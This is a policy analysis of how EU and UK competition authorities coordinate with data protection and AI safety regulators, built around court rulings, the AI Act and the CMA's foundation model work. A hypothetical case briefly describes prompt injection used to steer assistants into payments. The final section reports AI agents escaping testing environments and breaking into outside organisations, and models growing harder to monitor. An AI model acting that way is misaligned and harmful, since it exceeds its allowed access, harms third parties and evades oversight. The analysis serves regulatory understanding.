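The Bundeskartellamt had done most of this before anyone required it to. In 2018 it contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities. None of them was investigating Meta's conduct, and none objected. The Court said this appeared to be enough, but left the Düsseldorf court to verify it. Meta changed how it handles the data and withdrew its appeal in October 2024.

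This duty is stronger than most duties to consult. A data protection authority's earlier decision on the GDPR binds a competition authority, whereas the CMA is free to depart from Ofcom's advice. The procedure also prevents deadlock, because the competition authority can continue its case if the data protection authority does not reply within a "reasonable" time. However, the Court did not define "reasonable" or create an information gateway. Germany already had a gateway, in a law that lets competition and data protection authorities exchange even trade secrets if they need them for their work. In a country without such a law, officials might have to consult each other about documents they cannot share.

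### From data protection to AI safety

The judgment is about the GDPR, but the duty of sincere cooperation applies across EU law. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, supervise most AI systems under the AI Act. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), a legal commentary on the Act, concludes that these authorities should also work with other authorities whose laws apply to AI.

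Suppose, in the hypothetical case of Alder and Birch, that a national competition authority investigates why Alder cut Birch off from its AI model. Alder replies that the AI Act required it to, because makers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks. The authority now has to interpret the Act. By the Court's reasoning, it should check whether the AI Office has already ruled on the point and, if not, ask the Office for its view. Alder could appeal if the authority skipped this step.

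But Alder might argue, without relying on the AI Act, that Birch's product is dangerous. The competition authority could then assess the danger as part of its own case, and it is much less clear that it would have to consult anyone, even though the danger would be the same. The Court wrote its procedure for cases in which one authority interprets another's law, so it does not clearly cover a competition remedy that is legal under the AI Act but makes a model easier to misuse.

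It is also uncertain how the ruling applies to the Commission. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), an analysis of the judgment, finds reason to believe that the Commission could rely on GDPR breaches in the same way. The Commission would then presumably have to consult the data protection authorities too. This offers little guidance on the relationship between DG COMP and the AI Office, because they are parts of the same institution and the duty of sincere cooperation mainly governs relations between separate institutions.

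### The AI Office's place in the Commission

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, six months before the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the Office part of DG CONNECT and subject to that department's annual management plan. Its first officials came from the department's existing staff. Besides enforcing the AI Act, the Office has to monitor AI markets, work with start-ups and contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

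The decision does not mention DG COMP. It requires the Office to work with "other relevant" departments and names only one partner within the Commission, a centre that studies algorithms and can help with testing. It also preserves the functions of all other departments, so DG COMP keeps its full powers over AI companies.

The closest formal link is through the DMA. If an AI system also falls under another law that the Commission enforces, the Office must ensure that enforcement of the two laws is "fully coordinated". The decision gives the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content online, as examples. DG COMP and DG CONNECT enforce the DMA together, so a case about a gatekeeper's AI assistant should bring the Office and DG COMP into contact. It is less clear whether the clause covers ordinary competition cases, such as those about abuse of dominance. The DMA and the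 Digital Services Act are only examples, but both regulate online platforms, so the clause could be read as limited to laws of that kind.

Under another clause, the Office is supposed to set up forums where AI developers can share good practice and help write codes of conduct. It must do this "in line with applicable competition rules". The clause makes clear that an invitation from the Office does not exempt anyone from Article 101 of the EU Treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. But the decision does not require a competition official to attend the forums or see their agendas, and it does not set out how developers can find out in advance whether they can lawfully discuss a topic.

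The Office and DG COMP do not appear to have published a memorandum of understanding. They rely on the Commission's ordinary procedures, under which a department consults others with a legitimate interest before it sends a draft decision to the commissioners. Officials from both can also meet through their joint work on the DMA and the High-Level Group. If the departments disagree, the question can go to the commissioners, who decide collectively and can vote. This gives the Commission an advantage over the DRCF, which has nobody who can impose an answer. However, the Commission's process is less open, because it does not normally publish what its departments tell each other, whereas a company can read the British memoranda to see when the CMA will contact Ofcom.

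### What Article 74(2) requires

The AI Act contains one direct duty to inform competition authorities, in Article 74(2). Market surveillance authorities must report every year to the Commission and "relevant national competition authorities" any information from their work that "may be of potential interest" for applying EU competition law, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page.

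This threshold is low, because the authority does not need to suspect a breach of competition law or analyse the market. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the authority can see the documentation and the developer's training and testing data. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and other checks have not been enough. A competition authority normally has to be investigating something before it can ask a company for such material, and the Court of Justice requires the Commission to explain how its requests relate to the suspected breach. The annual reports could therefore alert competition officials to conduct that they had no reason to look for.

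The weak point is that authorities have to report competition matters only once a year. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to report "without delay", but legislators changed this, though they kept the faster wording for some banking matters. The table compares the reporting rules in Articles 74 and 75.

| Who reports | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | The Commission and national competition authorities | Information of potential interest for competition law | Every year |
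| Market surveillance authorities | The Commission | Uses of AI that the Act prohibits, and the measures taken | Every year |
| Market surveillance authorities that supervise certain banks | The European Central Bank | Information of potential interest for supervising banks | Without delay |
| The AI Office | A market surveillance authority that cannot get the facts about a model | Information relevant to whether a high-risk system complies | Within 30 days of the request |

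The duty is also one-way, since Article 74(2) does not require a competition authority that learns of a dangerous AI system to tell a market surveillance authority. A merger official who finds emails about shortened safety tests would need a legal basis other than Article 74(2) to share them.

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the authorities have worked under it for less than a year. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou call its approach to cooperation "rather vague" and worry that its lack of detail on information exchange between authorities will hinder enforcement. Many countries will have several market surveillance authorities for AI, including financial and data protection regulators, and each will have to work out what a competition authority wants to know.

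### A finding about a hiring tool

Suppose a company called Linden sells software that ranks job applicants and also owns a job website. Linden built the software on another company's AI model. In February, a market surveillance authority checks the software for bias. Its inspectors notice that applicants from rival job websites get lower scores than equally qualified applicants from Linden's own site.

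The inspectors may not recognise the pattern as a competition problem, because they are looking for discrimination against people. They may record it as a flaw in the training data, ask Linden to fix it, and close the file. A competition official would want to know whether Linden is using its position in hiring software to take business from other job sites. Article 74 does not require the inspectors to have any training in competition law. A country could reduce this problem by giving both jobs to one body, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act* notes that member states may choose a competition authority to enforce the Act.

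**Sending the report.** Even if the inspectors recognise the problem, competition officials won't learn of the pattern until eleven months after the inspection if the inspectors' authority reports it in its annual report in January. By then, employers may have stopped advertising on the rival sites. The annual report is the minimum the Act requires, so the inspectors could probably call the national competition authority sooner. But a cautious lawyer might tell them to wait, because the report is what the Act clearly covers.

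The report goes to the national competition authority and to the Commission, but Article 74(2) does not specify which Commission department. The AI Office is the obvious contact for an authority that enforces the AI Act, so its staff may have to spot the paragraph about job websites and forward it to DG COMP, the Commission's competition department. If Linden sells its software across Europe, DG COMP may be better placed than a national authority to take the case, and the two can discuss this in the European Competition Network.

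Neither DG COMP nor the national authority has to reply to a report, open a case, or explain why it did nothing. Competition authorities need to choose their cases, and a duty to investigate every tip would overwhelm them. A duty to reply, like the one the CMA owes Ofcom, would take much less work. The inspectors in the Linden case may never find out whether anyone read their report, so they have little reason to write a better one next year.

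**Getting the evidence.** Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets and source code, but these rules do not affect authorities' obligations to exchange information (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Article 74(2) is such an obligation, so it works as an information gateway. How much information can be shared through it is less clear. The inspectors can surely describe the pattern in the scores, but they may hesitate to attach Linden's code or training data.

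The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 1992 case about Spanish banks. It let national authorities open an investigation because of confidential information that companies had given the Commission for another purpose, but did not let them use that information as evidence. If the Court took the same view of AI Act reports, DG COMP could open an investigation because of the tip but would have to ask Linden for the evidence.

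Some of that proof might be gone. Market surveillance authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the inspectors closed their file in June, they might have deleted the scores before the report went out in January. Linden would have to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but this might not include every version of the data. The deletion rule protects companies for good reason, but it would do less harm to competition cases if the authorities reported more often than once a year.

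### Whether the duty reaches the AI Office

Linden's case goes to a national authority because Linden uses another company's model. If Linden had built the model too, the case would go to the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces the rule that legislators adopted in 2024. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, the Office supervises the system and has "all the powers of a market surveillance authority". (Amendments in 2026 gave the Office sole charge of more systems under Article 75.) Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, only the Commission can enforce the rules for the models themselves, and it must entrust this work to the Office.

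It is doubtful whether the Office has to report under Article 74(2). The duty falls on market surveillance authorities, which the Act defines as national bodies, and Article 75 gives the Office their powers without mentioning their duties. The Commission is also one of the two recipients of the reports, so the Office would be reporting partly to its own institution. The Act's drafters would probably have explained how that should work if they had intended it. It could still be argued that the duties come with the powers, since legislators wanted the Office to stand in for the national authorities.

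Article 74(2) requires national authorities to report what they find about competition, even when they are checking a small firm's hiring tool. It probably does not require the same of the AI Office, which supervises the companies that competition authorities worry about most. Officials at the Office may learn how a leading developer decides who gets access to its best model and probably would not have to tell anyone.

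The gap could limit what the Office shares with DG COMP, even though both belong to the Commission and their officials may talk without a legal duty to do so. Article 78's confidentiality rules bind the Commission too, and without a clear duty to report, the Office cannot easily use the exception that helps national authorities. It could describe a practice to DG COMP in general terms, but a company could object if the Office handed over confidential files. National competition authorities are in a worse position. If the duty in Article 74(2) does not apply to the Office, they have no right under that article to hear from it and would depend on DG COMP to pass on what it learned.

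### What competition authorities asked for in 2024

The French competition authority published an opinion on generative AI on 28 June 2024, about two weeks after the AI Act was signed. It worried about control over what developers need, above all chips, cloud computing, data and skilled staff. It pointed to the industry's dependence on Nvidia's chip-programming software and to large technology companies' investments in AI developers. Among its ten proposals, it asked the Commission to consider using the DMA for cloud services that sell access to AI models, and to collect more information about minority stakes in AI companies.

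In one proposal, the competition authority asked the AI Office and whichever French authority would enforce the AI Act to make sure that the Act did not stop smaller companies from starting up or growing, and that the largest companies did not turn it to their own advantage. It also called for international coordination, because many governments and organisations were working on rules for AI.

The first part of that request fits the Office's job of supporting start-ups. The second is harder to carry out. A large developer might, for instance, give customers the paperwork they need to comply with the AI Act only if they also buy its cloud services. AI Office staff could see that the paperwork was complete and miss that condition. They would need competition officials to tell them what to look for, and the opinion did not set up a way for them to do so.

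On 23 July 2024 the heads of the CMA, the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division signed a joint statement on AI with Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner. They shared the French authority's concern about chips, computing power, data and staff. They also warned that large companies could extend their power into AI, and could use partnerships and investments to steer or absorb potential rivals. They supported fair dealing, a choice of products and business models, and AI products that work with other companies' products. The statement created no new powers, and the signatories stressed that each authority would still make its own decisions under its own laws.

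The signatories said little about AI safety bodies, although all three governments had set one up by then. They came closest to discussing safety in a passage on companies that refuse to make their products work with others, where they promised to look closely at any claim that doing so would sacrifice privacy or security. The CMA had examined Apple's arguments about cloud gaming in this way, and could compare parental controls and age ratings itself. It would need experts who can test AI models to check a developer's claim that outside access would help people make weapons, and the statement made no arrangement for borrowing them.

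## 2023–2024: British regulators turn to AI models

In March 2023 the British government decided to leave AI regulation to existing regulators. That November it opened the AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) to test the most advanced models. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was studying the companies that build those models, and in 2024 Parliament gave it new powers over the largest technology firms. The Institute had no formal role in the CMA's work.

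### Existing regulators and a separate testing body

The government published its plan in a white paper on 29 March 2023. It ruled out a new AI regulator, as Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation* reported, and asked existing regulators to follow five shared principles. The principles, listed on the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) page, cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision and have it put right. Under this approach, the FCA would look at a bank's AI lending software and the ICO at the personal data the software uses, but neither would be responsible for the underlying model.

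To deal with such gaps, the government proposed its own central function to coordinate, oversee and evaluate the system, according to *AI regulation* (2023) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The law firm Walker Morris (2023) explains that this function would monitor new risks and gaps between regulators' remits. If a serious risk fell into a gap, regulators and the government would work out a response, which might include changing the law. The DRCF welcomed the white paper's recognition that regulators need to coordinate closely.

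The government confirmed the approach in February 2024. For the time being, it decided not to legally require regulators to apply the principles, but it offered £10 million to improve their skills, according to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. It also asked them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. A regulator that ignored the principles would therefore face questions from ministers but would not break any law.

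The Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent a few months studying the risks of advanced models, and took over its safety research. DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The Institute therefore had less of a stake in the industry's growth than the EU's AI Office did.

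In its founding paper for the Institute, the UK government wrote that the Institute would not decide whether a company could release a model, and would not certify any model as safe. It would share findings with regulators where appropriate and send information to DSIT's Central AI Risk Function.

The founding paper also touches on competition law, which can limit what AI companies tell each other. The government suggested that the Institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". For example, a company that found a way round its model's safeguards could tell the Institute, which could then warn other companies. But rivals can also break competition law by passing sensitive information through a third party, so the Institute would need to know what it could safely pass on, and the CMA was the obvious body to ask.

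The founding paper, the CMA's reports on AI models and the 2024 Act mention no formal agreement between the Institute and the CMA. The Institute was also not eligible to join the DRCF, but information could reach the CMA indirectly through the government. The DRCF planned to share knowledge with the central AI function in 2024–25 (Kowalski and Hunt, 2024, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum publishes Workplan for 2024/25*). The Institute could pass a test result to DSIT, which could then pass it to the CMA if a DSIT official realised that a competition authority would want it.

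### The CMA's review of foundation models

In May 2023 the CMA began a review of foundation models, large AI models that companies can adapt to many tasks. It wanted to know how the market might develop, how that could affect competition and consumers, and which principles should guide companies. It consulted about 70 organisations and experts and published its first report that September. The CMA warned that weak competition, or developers who ignored consumer law, could expose people to false information and fraud, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models and Guiding Principles* (2023).

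The first report proposed seven principles, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick?* lists. The CMA settled on six in April 2024, when it stopped treating flexibility as a separate principle:

- **Access:** developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restrictions.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains different kinds of models and business models.
- **Choice:** customers can switch between models and are not locked in to one supplier.
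- **Fair dealing:** companies do not use bundling or favour their own products to shut out better ones.
- **Transparency:** customers know enough about a model's risks and limits to make informed choices.
- **Accountability:** each company takes responsibility for the parts of the supply chain it controls.

The principles are not binding. The CMA urged companies to follow them and said that if competition suffered, it would use its existing powers and those Parliament was about to give it.

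The CMA worried most that companies already powerful in other digital markets would come to control this one too. In *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update to its review, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. In a typical deal, a cloud company might invest in a developer, supply it with computing power and sell its models to customers. The CMA accepted that independent developers may need such deals to succeed. But a large company could also use them to weaken a future rival, and the CMA suspected that some companies had structured their deals to avoid merger control.

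The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said it would be more concerned about a partnership if one partner already controlled something developers need, if the models were highly capable, or if one company gained influence over the other's development work. By then it was looking into Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models*. By March 2025 the CMA had closed all four inquiries without taking action. It concluded that the three partnerships did not qualify for merger review, and that the Inflection hiring did qualify but did not threaten competition.

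### What the CMA said about safety

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), a longer report that followed the update, briefly discusses AI regulation. The CMA wrote that safety was not directly within its remit, but that it should make sure people who write safety rules understand how those rules affect competition. It saw a risk that rules could be so burdensome that only large companies could comply. It therefore supported a proposal from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee to make market competition an explicit aim of the government's AI policy.

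The CMA was warning about future rules, since Britain had no binding safety rules for developers of AI models. It did not say which rules would go too far or estimate what they might cost a small developer. It had raised the concern with other regulators through the DRCF, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK competition regulator updates on AI foundation models*. None of these regulators was responsible for testing dangerous models, so the discussion lacked the people best able to explain which tests were worth their cost.

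The CMA also argued that safety and competition can help each other. Customers may be more willing to try an unfamiliar company's model if rules make models more reliable, and companies that have to compete for customers have a reason to make their models safer. That incentive is strongest for faults customers notice, such as wrong answers, and customers may not care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. The CMA did not mention in this passage that competition can also tempt a developer to cut its tests short to release a model first.

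Open models, which anyone can download, gave the CMA a more specific problem. One developer told it that companies that keep control of their models can add several layers of safeguards and watch for misuse, while criminals can strip the safeguards from an open model and run it on their own computers. Another participant replied that openness lets more people examine a model and report its faults. The CMA thought that both kinds of model carried risks and needed safeguards. But it said it would be concerned if customers had less choice because the market no longer sustained a range of models, including open ones. A safety body that wanted to restrict the most capable open models would probably have to answer that concern.

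The CMA's work came closest to the Institute's on the accountability principle. The CMA enforces consumer law as well as competition law, so it has an interest in whether AI products mislead people. It wanted developers to attack their own models to find weaknesses, and to give the companies that build on those models enough accurate information to judge the risks. The Institute was developing tests for similar weaknesses, but the CMA could learn from them only through informal contact. The CMA's joint statement with the American and EU authorities in July 2024 did not change this.

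### The AI and Digital Hub

A company with a new AI product may have to ask several regulators for advice and work out how their answers fit together. In April 2024 the DRCF opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year trial in which its four member regulators answered questions jointly. According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), applicants needed an innovative product that used AI or other digital technology and could benefit consumers, businesses or the economy. Their question also had to concern at least two of the four regulators. The advice was free, informal and non-binding.

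One regulator took the lead on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve the text. Policy and legal specialists drafted the answers, and a board of directors from the four regulators met every two weeks to settle problems.

The Hub received 30 applications, mostly from very small companies and mostly about AI. It gave nine applicants full answers and another eleven partial help. The rest did not meet the criteria, did not provide enough information or stopped responding. (The DRCF's earlier annual report put the number of organisations helped at 17, according to Whittaker's *DRCF publishes annual report and work-plan*.) The regulators also published eight anonymous case studies for companies with similar questions.

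The target was to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Some applicants did not know enough about the rules to ask a clear question, and some regulators were still writing their own guidance. The four regulators also had different approval procedures and were willing to take different amounts of risk. Staff sped up the process by talking to applicants earlier and sharing rough drafts with each other. The DRCF acknowledges that the regulators' answers were not yet fully cohesive.

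The project cost £1.27 million, including £256,000 to set it up. That is about £63,000 for each organisation that received any help, although a permanent service would not have to pay the set-up costs again.

The DRCF hired the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the trial. Users told the evaluators that they understood the rules better and had saved time and money. One company made Britain a priority market after receiving advice, and another said it would otherwise have launched without knowing what rules applied. These impressions come from a small group of users who received free advice, so they are weak evidence about whether the Hub made products safer or brought them to market sooner. The regulators reported that they had learned to work together better.

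The evaluators recommended a modest expansion, with simple and complex questions handled separately and more events on particular topics. The DRCF ended the trial but decided to keep offering informal advice, along with webinars and short projects on specific themes.

The regulators needed at least three months to agree on what to tell the Hub's users, even though those users wanted to follow the rules. In a dispute like the one between Alder and Birch, the companies would be opponents, and one of the main questions would be how dangerous the product was. None of the Hub's four members tests AI models for such dangers.

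### Whom the CMA has to consult

The 2024 Act lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity, such as running a phone operating system. According to the CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance*, the company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, and the CMA has nine months to investigate. Once a company has the status, the CMA can impose "conduct requirements", which are rules written for that company.

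The CMA's duty to consult Ofcom is one of five consultation duties in section 107 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, in force since January 2025. The test for when the CMA must consult depends on the regulator.

| Regulator | When the CMA must consult it |
|---|---|
| FCA | The CMA thinks both may have competition powers over the matter |
| Ofcom | The CMA thinks both may have competition powers over the matter |
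| ICO | The CMA's plan is likely to seriously impede the ICO's work on data protection, electronic privacy or network security |
| Bank of England | The plan is likely to seriously impede its work on financial stability |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers | The plan is likely to seriously impede its work on keeping those firms sound or protecting insurance customers |

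If the CMA plans to make a platform share personal data and this would undermine the ICO's work, it must ask the ICO first. A safety regulator would want the same kind of protection, but Ofcom's online safety work has none, and the AI Security Institute is not on the Act's list of regulators. *Digital markets communications and media* says Ofcom will work with the CMA where online safety and the new competition rules overlap, but the Act leaves this to the two regulators.

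The CMA decides whether each test applies, and the exception for burdensome consultations covers all five regulators. The duties also apply to only some of the CMA's decisions. The CMA and Ofcom's 2024 memorandum lists giving a company strategic market status and imposing a conduct requirement among these decisions, but not investigating whether the company has broken such a requirement. Companies are most likely to defend themselves on safety grounds during that kind of investigation.

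### A platform that restricts rivals for safety

Suppose a company called Rowan makes the operating system on most British phones and has strategic market status. The CMA requires it to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to the phone that its own assistant has. But Rowan blocks rival assistants from doing anything inside other apps, explaining that a web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an assistant into sending the user's money to a thief. Hazel, which makes a rival assistant, complains to the CMA.

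The CMA opens an investigation, which it normally has to finish within six months. Rowan can rely on the "countervailing benefits exemption" in section 29 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, but it has to make the case itself and, according to the CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*, should support it with "clear and compelling evidence". If the CMA already weighed the danger when it wrote the requirement, Rowan has to explain why its old arguments matter in this case, not just repeat them. It can also add evidence that it could not reasonably have provided earlier. Rowan must meet all five of the exemption's conditions.

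**The restriction benefits users.** The CMA's guidance names user security as a possible benefit and suggests that an independent expert could verify it. Suppose an expert finds that hidden instructions work against rival assistants in 6 of every 100 attempts, and against Rowan's own assistant in 5 of every 100. If people who cannot use Hazel's assistant switch to Rowan's, the restriction prevents about one successful attack per hundred attempts. The figure for rival assistants alone would make the benefit look larger than it is.

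**The benefits outweigh the harm to competition.** The more the restriction harms competition, the greater the benefits have to be. Rowan's restriction harms competition a lot, because an assistant that cannot book a train or send a message is of little use. The CMA would have to compare a small reduction in theft with worse assistants and higher prices, possibly over many years. The guidance tells it to consider both the short and the long term, but does not provide a common measure for such different effects.

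**Users could not get the benefits without the restriction.** Bird & Bird's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumer Bill Passes* (2024) notes that the bill originally required the conduct to be "indispensable", but the government changed the wording. The change may not matter much, since the CMA says the new test is similar to an indispensability test in older competition law. Rowan has to show that no reasonable or practical way to protect users would harm competition less. If asking users to confirm every payment on a separate screen would stop most thefts, for instance, Rowan's defence fails on this condition.

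The restriction must be proportionate, so Rowan must not harm competition more than it needs to. Rowan describes a danger involving payments, but it has also stopped Hazel's assistant from adding dates to a calendar.

For the exemption to apply, the restriction must not eliminate or prevent effective competition. If no rival could compete effectively under Rowan's restriction, the exemption would be unavailable even if the danger were very serious.

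Rowan would probably lose. It would have a better chance if it blocked only payments, and only for assistants that failed a security test its own assistant also had to pass. If the evidence then met all five conditions, the CMA would have to close the case and treat Rowan as if it had not broken the requirement. Otherwise the CMA could fine Rowan and order it to allow access. It could also order temporary access during the investigation, for example if Hazel was about to suffer significant damage. Hazel's assistant might then get access to people's payments before anyone had finished checking whether it was safe.

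The exemption works less well for dangers to the wider public, because only benefits to users or potential users of the platform count. Rowan's users are the people who might lose money, so its argument at least qualifies. A company that restricted access to an AI model to keep criminals from attacking hospitals would mostly be protecting people who had never used the model. The company could argue that many of them are potential users, or the CMA could drop the case because it was not a priority, but neither is a reliable way to deal with a serious risk.

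The Act does not require the CMA to ask others whether Rowan's evidence is sound. Ofcom can answer the CMA's questions informally under their memorandum, but the security of AI assistants is closer to the Institute's expertise. The CMA could ask the Institute to repeat the expert's tests. The Institute could refuse, and it might hesitate if Rowan was one of the companies that voluntarily let it test new models before release.

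## 2025–2026: The EU AI Office gains enforcement powers

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to put the AI Office in sole charge of more of large technology companies' AI products. On 2 August the Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and by October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Meanwhile, DG COMP made Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. Legislators gave the Office powers much like DG COMP's but added no rules on how the two should work together.

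### Which AI systems moved to the Office

The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Negotiators agreed on a text on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final version, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

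The 2024 version of Article 75 covered systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A company could have argued that it did not apply if one subsidiary made the model and another made the product. The new version treats companies in the same group as one developer. It also covers AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, which is a service the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

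| AI system | Supervisor under the 2024 text | Supervisor under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A chatbot that runs on a model from another company in the same group | National authority, on a strict reading | AI Office |
| An AI feature in a very large platform that runs on an outside company's model | National authority | AI Office |
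| An independent firm's hiring tool that runs on an outside company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Software that helps run a power grid, from a company that also made the model | AI Office | National authority |

The power grid example is one of several exceptions. National authorities also keep responsibility for supervising AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and some AI from banks, police forces and border agencies. The Office supervises the company that provides a system, but usually not its customers, so national authorities still supervise an employer that uses a chatbot to screen applicants.

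The Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models and supervised the largest platforms. According to the law's preamble (European Union, 2026), legislators had it also supervise the AI systems linked to those models and platforms because they thought it would then apply the rules more coherently.

For now, its national authority would still supervise Linden, the hypothetical company with the hiring software and the job website. The Office would take over if the website became a very large platform and Linden built the software into it. A competition authority is most likely to care about the products that moved to the Office, because they belong to companies with a very large number of users or a model of their own.

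### Powers that resemble DG COMP's

Most of the Office's new powers over AI systems closely follow the EU's 2003 regulation on competition procedure, so they would be familiar to officials at DG COMP. A company may decline to answer a simple request for information, but the Office can fine it for a misleading reply. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company has to answer.

Officials can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, ask staff for explanations and seal offices. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review its necessity or demand the Office's case file. The Office can make a company's promises legally binding. It can also charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate.

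The Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works, or to keep data that the Office needs to check compliance. If the Office were in charge of the Linden case, it could at least make Linden keep the originals of the applicants' scores, in case the inspectors deleted their copy too soon.

Like DG COMP, the Office is limited in how it can use the information it collects, and the new Article 75a allows use only for the purposes of the AI Act. Suppose Alder, the company that cut off its customer Birch, also sells a chatbot that runs on its own model. The Office inspects Alder because of the chatbot and finds an email in which a manager proposes cutting off Birch to protect Alder's sales. DG COMP probably could not use that copy as evidence. If the Court of Justice followed its 1992 ruling on the Spanish banks, DG COMP could still open an investigation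 after a tip from the Office and ask Alder for the email. But a cautious lawyer at the Office might advise against giving the tip.

These powers apply to AI systems. Other articles cover the underlying models and let the Office request information, test a model, and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who has to help the Office, and whom it has to help

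The authorities that apply the AI Act must "cooperate actively" with the AI Office and give it the assistance it needs, including during inspections. A national market surveillance authority can investigate on the Office's behalf. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help and can call the police.

The Office must also send a copy of each information request about an AI system to the market surveillance authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. It must tell that authority before an inspection, and notify the authorities concerned before it takes a system off their markets. A market surveillance authority that has good reason to suspect a breach can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has four months to explain whether it will act.

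A competition authority has none of these rights unless its country has also given it a role under the AI Act. It can write to the Office like anyone else, but the Office does not have to reply within four months. The Office's duty to consult covers only authorities involved in applying the Act, and only "where appropriate".

The same amendments give bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a much stronger link to market surveillance authorities. These bodies can ask an authority for any documentation they need to do their job. The authority must provide it without undue delay, getting it from the company first if necessary. The two must also help each other and exchange information. Legislators left Article 74(2) and its annual report unchanged, though they could have given competition authorities similar rights.

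The preamble also explains how the Office should work with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. They should exchange views regularly, coordinate their enforcement and take account of each other's fines. They can reuse each other's information only if the company agrees. On the Commission's side, both teams belong to DG CONNECT, so they could easily meet without these instructions. The preamble has no similar instructions for the Office and DG COMP.

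### Enforcement begins

Makers of general-purpose models have had to follow the AI Act since August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate them, order them to make changes or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On the same day, the Commission also gained powers to enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and new transparency rules began to apply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

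The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, from experience as a lawyer for AI companies, that the Office had been very cooperative until then. It now expected companies to have their documentation ready. Companies with the most capable models also had to answer questions about their duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

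The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model. Birch could use one to report that Alder was withholding technical documentation Birch needed to comply with the AI Act. A competition official might see such a complaint as a sign that Alder was abusing a dominant position, but the Office does not appear to have published a procedure for passing complaints to DG COMP.

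In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

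Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, confirmed on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details by late November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

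The Office may not have the power to act on the answers. The AI Act does not cover research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's computers is operating in such conditions. If these lawyers are right, the Office will depend on companies' goodwill to learn about their tests, much like Britain's AI Security Institute.

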